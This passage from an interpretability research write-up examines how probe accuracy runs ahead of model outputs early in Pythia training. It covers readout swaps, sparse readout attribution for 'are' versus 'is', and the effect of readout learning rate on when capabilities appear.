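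The same thing happens to attribution scores, because the gradient of the margin with respect to the final hidden state is this difference between rows. A latent that affects only the plural direction scores zero with the first readout and well above zero with the second, although the latent itself has not changed. For a latent in a middle layer, the gradient also passes through the layers after it, which may not yet use the latent either. He and colleagues did not calculate scores for activation latents, so it is unknown how many early scores this affects.

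They did show that the gap exists. They trained probes on final hidden states to tell whether a sentence called for a singular or plural verb, then compared the probes with the model's own choice of verb. They also tried the readouts of other checkpoints on the same hidden states, leaving out the final one. These are the accuracies for the sets of sentences where the probe started near chance:

| Model and sentences | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own output, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own output, step 2,000 |
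|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B, noun in between | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1B, simple | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, noun in between | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Dating agreement from the outputs would place it after step 512, although the information was already present. For the simple sentences, the gap is visible at only one or two checkpoints, so its length is uncertain. For relative clauses ("The author that admires the senators"), part of the gap remains in the fully trained Pythia-1B, whose own output reaches 0.79.

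The gap doesn't appear in every task. In choosing between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the output improved together. For indirect object identification, a probe on the untrained Pythia-6.9B was already 93% accurate, so high probe accuracy later in training is weak evidence of learning.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found a similar gap in small models trained on tasks such as copying and multiplication. Some of the gap arises because the probe is scored on single tokens and the model on whole answers. In the smallest model, the probe for multiplication was right 76% of the time. If errors were independent, that would give about 44% correct three-digit answers, which matches the model's accuracy. Copying is stronger evidence of a gap, because the probe was right on 81% of tokens, which would give about 35% correct five-token answers,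 but the model produced none.

### Swapping readouts

The table also shows that a slow readout can't be the whole explanation. At step 512, no intermediate readout did better than chance on the simple sentences, so switching to any of these would not have been enough unless the hidden states also changed.

There is better evidence of a lag in general next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing each Pythia-1B checkpoint's readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. But only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English, the main language of Pythia's training data. For English, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss at step 256 by 0.73 nats, and the best readout lowered it by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 nats at step 512. The lag is therefore large mainly for languages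 that Pythia saw rarely.

On the agreement task, hidden states from step 1,000 gave 80.0% accuracy with the step-1,000 readout and 92.5% with the final one. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the same hidden state gives "is" a higher score than "are" with the first readout and a lower score with the second. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. This result is hard to interpret because such a rotation can correct for a change of coordinates between checkpoints but may also undo part of what the readout learned.

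### Eight latents for "are" and "is"

Logits are linear in the readout's rows, so a dictionary of the readout can divide the difference between two logits into exact contributions, without the approximation that gradients involve. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for finished models. In Qwen3.5-2B, after a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash, the logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect". The latents contribute 20.43 to this difference, and the reconstruction error contributes −0.06.

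In the study of training, He and colleagues applied the idea to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000, read through the reconstructed final readout. Latent $i$ contributes on average

$$\text{attr}_i=\mathbb{E}\left[(a_{\text{right},i}-a_{\text{wrong},i})\;h\cdot D_i\;s\right]$$

where the $a$ terms are the latent's activations on the two answer tokens, $D_i$ is its final decoder vector, and $s$ undoes the earlier scaling. They chose the eight latents with the largest contributions on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half:

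| Task | All latents | Without the eight | Only the eight | Without eight similar latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.900 | 0.487 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| Completing "84 is greater than" | 0.512 | 0.084 | 0.894 | 0.500 |
| Indirect objects | 0.429 | 0.394 | 0.481 | 0.424 |

The similar latents matched the chosen ones in decoder norm, frequency and the sign of their contributions, so this is a demanding control. The eight latents were necessary and sufficient for agreement, but no small group of latents accounted for the margin on indirect objects.

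The agreement result is narrow because every sentence has the same two possible answers, "are" and "is". Eight latents account for the difference between those two words, and other verbs might need different ones. The test also combines early hidden states with a late readout, which never happens in training. A further check avoided this mismatch by using the step-1,000 readout. Removing the eight directions from the hidden states then lowered accuracy from 78% to 50%, although the directions made up at most 1% of the hidden states' length. The model was therefore already using those directions at step 1,000.

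### Changing how fast the readout learns

He and colleagues tested whether the readout's learning speed affects its timing by training three models of 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The models differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, or four times the normal rate. The median latent reached its largest norm at steps 128, 64 and 32 respectively.

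A faster readout also made the outputs match the hidden states sooner. The probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token would fall in. Its early lead over the model's own output was largest in the slow run, where it lasted until between steps 1,024 and 2,048. In the other runs, the lead was gone by step 1,024. In the slow run, hidden states from step 256 also gave a loss 0.91 nats lower with the readout from step 512 than with their own, while in the fast run each checkpoint's own readout gave the lowest loss.

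At step 128, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. A lower loss early in training can therefore reflect a faster readout rather than a better model.

This is good evidence that the readout's learning rate can shift these dates, but each setting had only one run. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect could be smaller in larger models. The hidden states also develop differently when the readout learns faster, so the experiment doesn't isolate the readout's effect as a swap does.

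The saved checkpoints are public (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Readout recipe-control models (31M, 4 matched arms)*). Someone could fit activation crosscoders to the slow and fast runs to test whether, when the readout learns faster, attribution scores rise sooner after a latent appears.

### Reporting early attribution scores

He et al. recommend reporting the model's own accuracy alongside a probe's accuracy, including its value at step 0, and the model's accuracy when its readout is replaced with those from other checkpoints. For attribution, this means running a probe and a readout swap on the same sentences and checkpoints used for the scores.

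If the probe is at chance, a score near zero probably means the final hidden state doesn't yet contain the information, at least in a form a linear probe can find. A second probe at the dictionary's layer would show whether the information is present there but later layers fail to pass it on. If the probe succeeds and another readout also gives the right answer, the model's own readout is probably why the score is low. If the probe succeeds but every readout fails, as at step 512, the information lies in a direction that none of them uses, and the hidden states still have to change.

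A researcher can also calculate a second attribution score using the probe's output instead of the difference between two logits. A latent that scores high on the probe and near zero on the logits contributes information that the model's output does not yet reflect. The probe should be trained on different sentences from those used for scoring, and the swap should also be tested with the readouts aligned. These checks matter most before step 2,000 for simple agreement in Pythia, but are worth making at every checkpoint for relative clauses.
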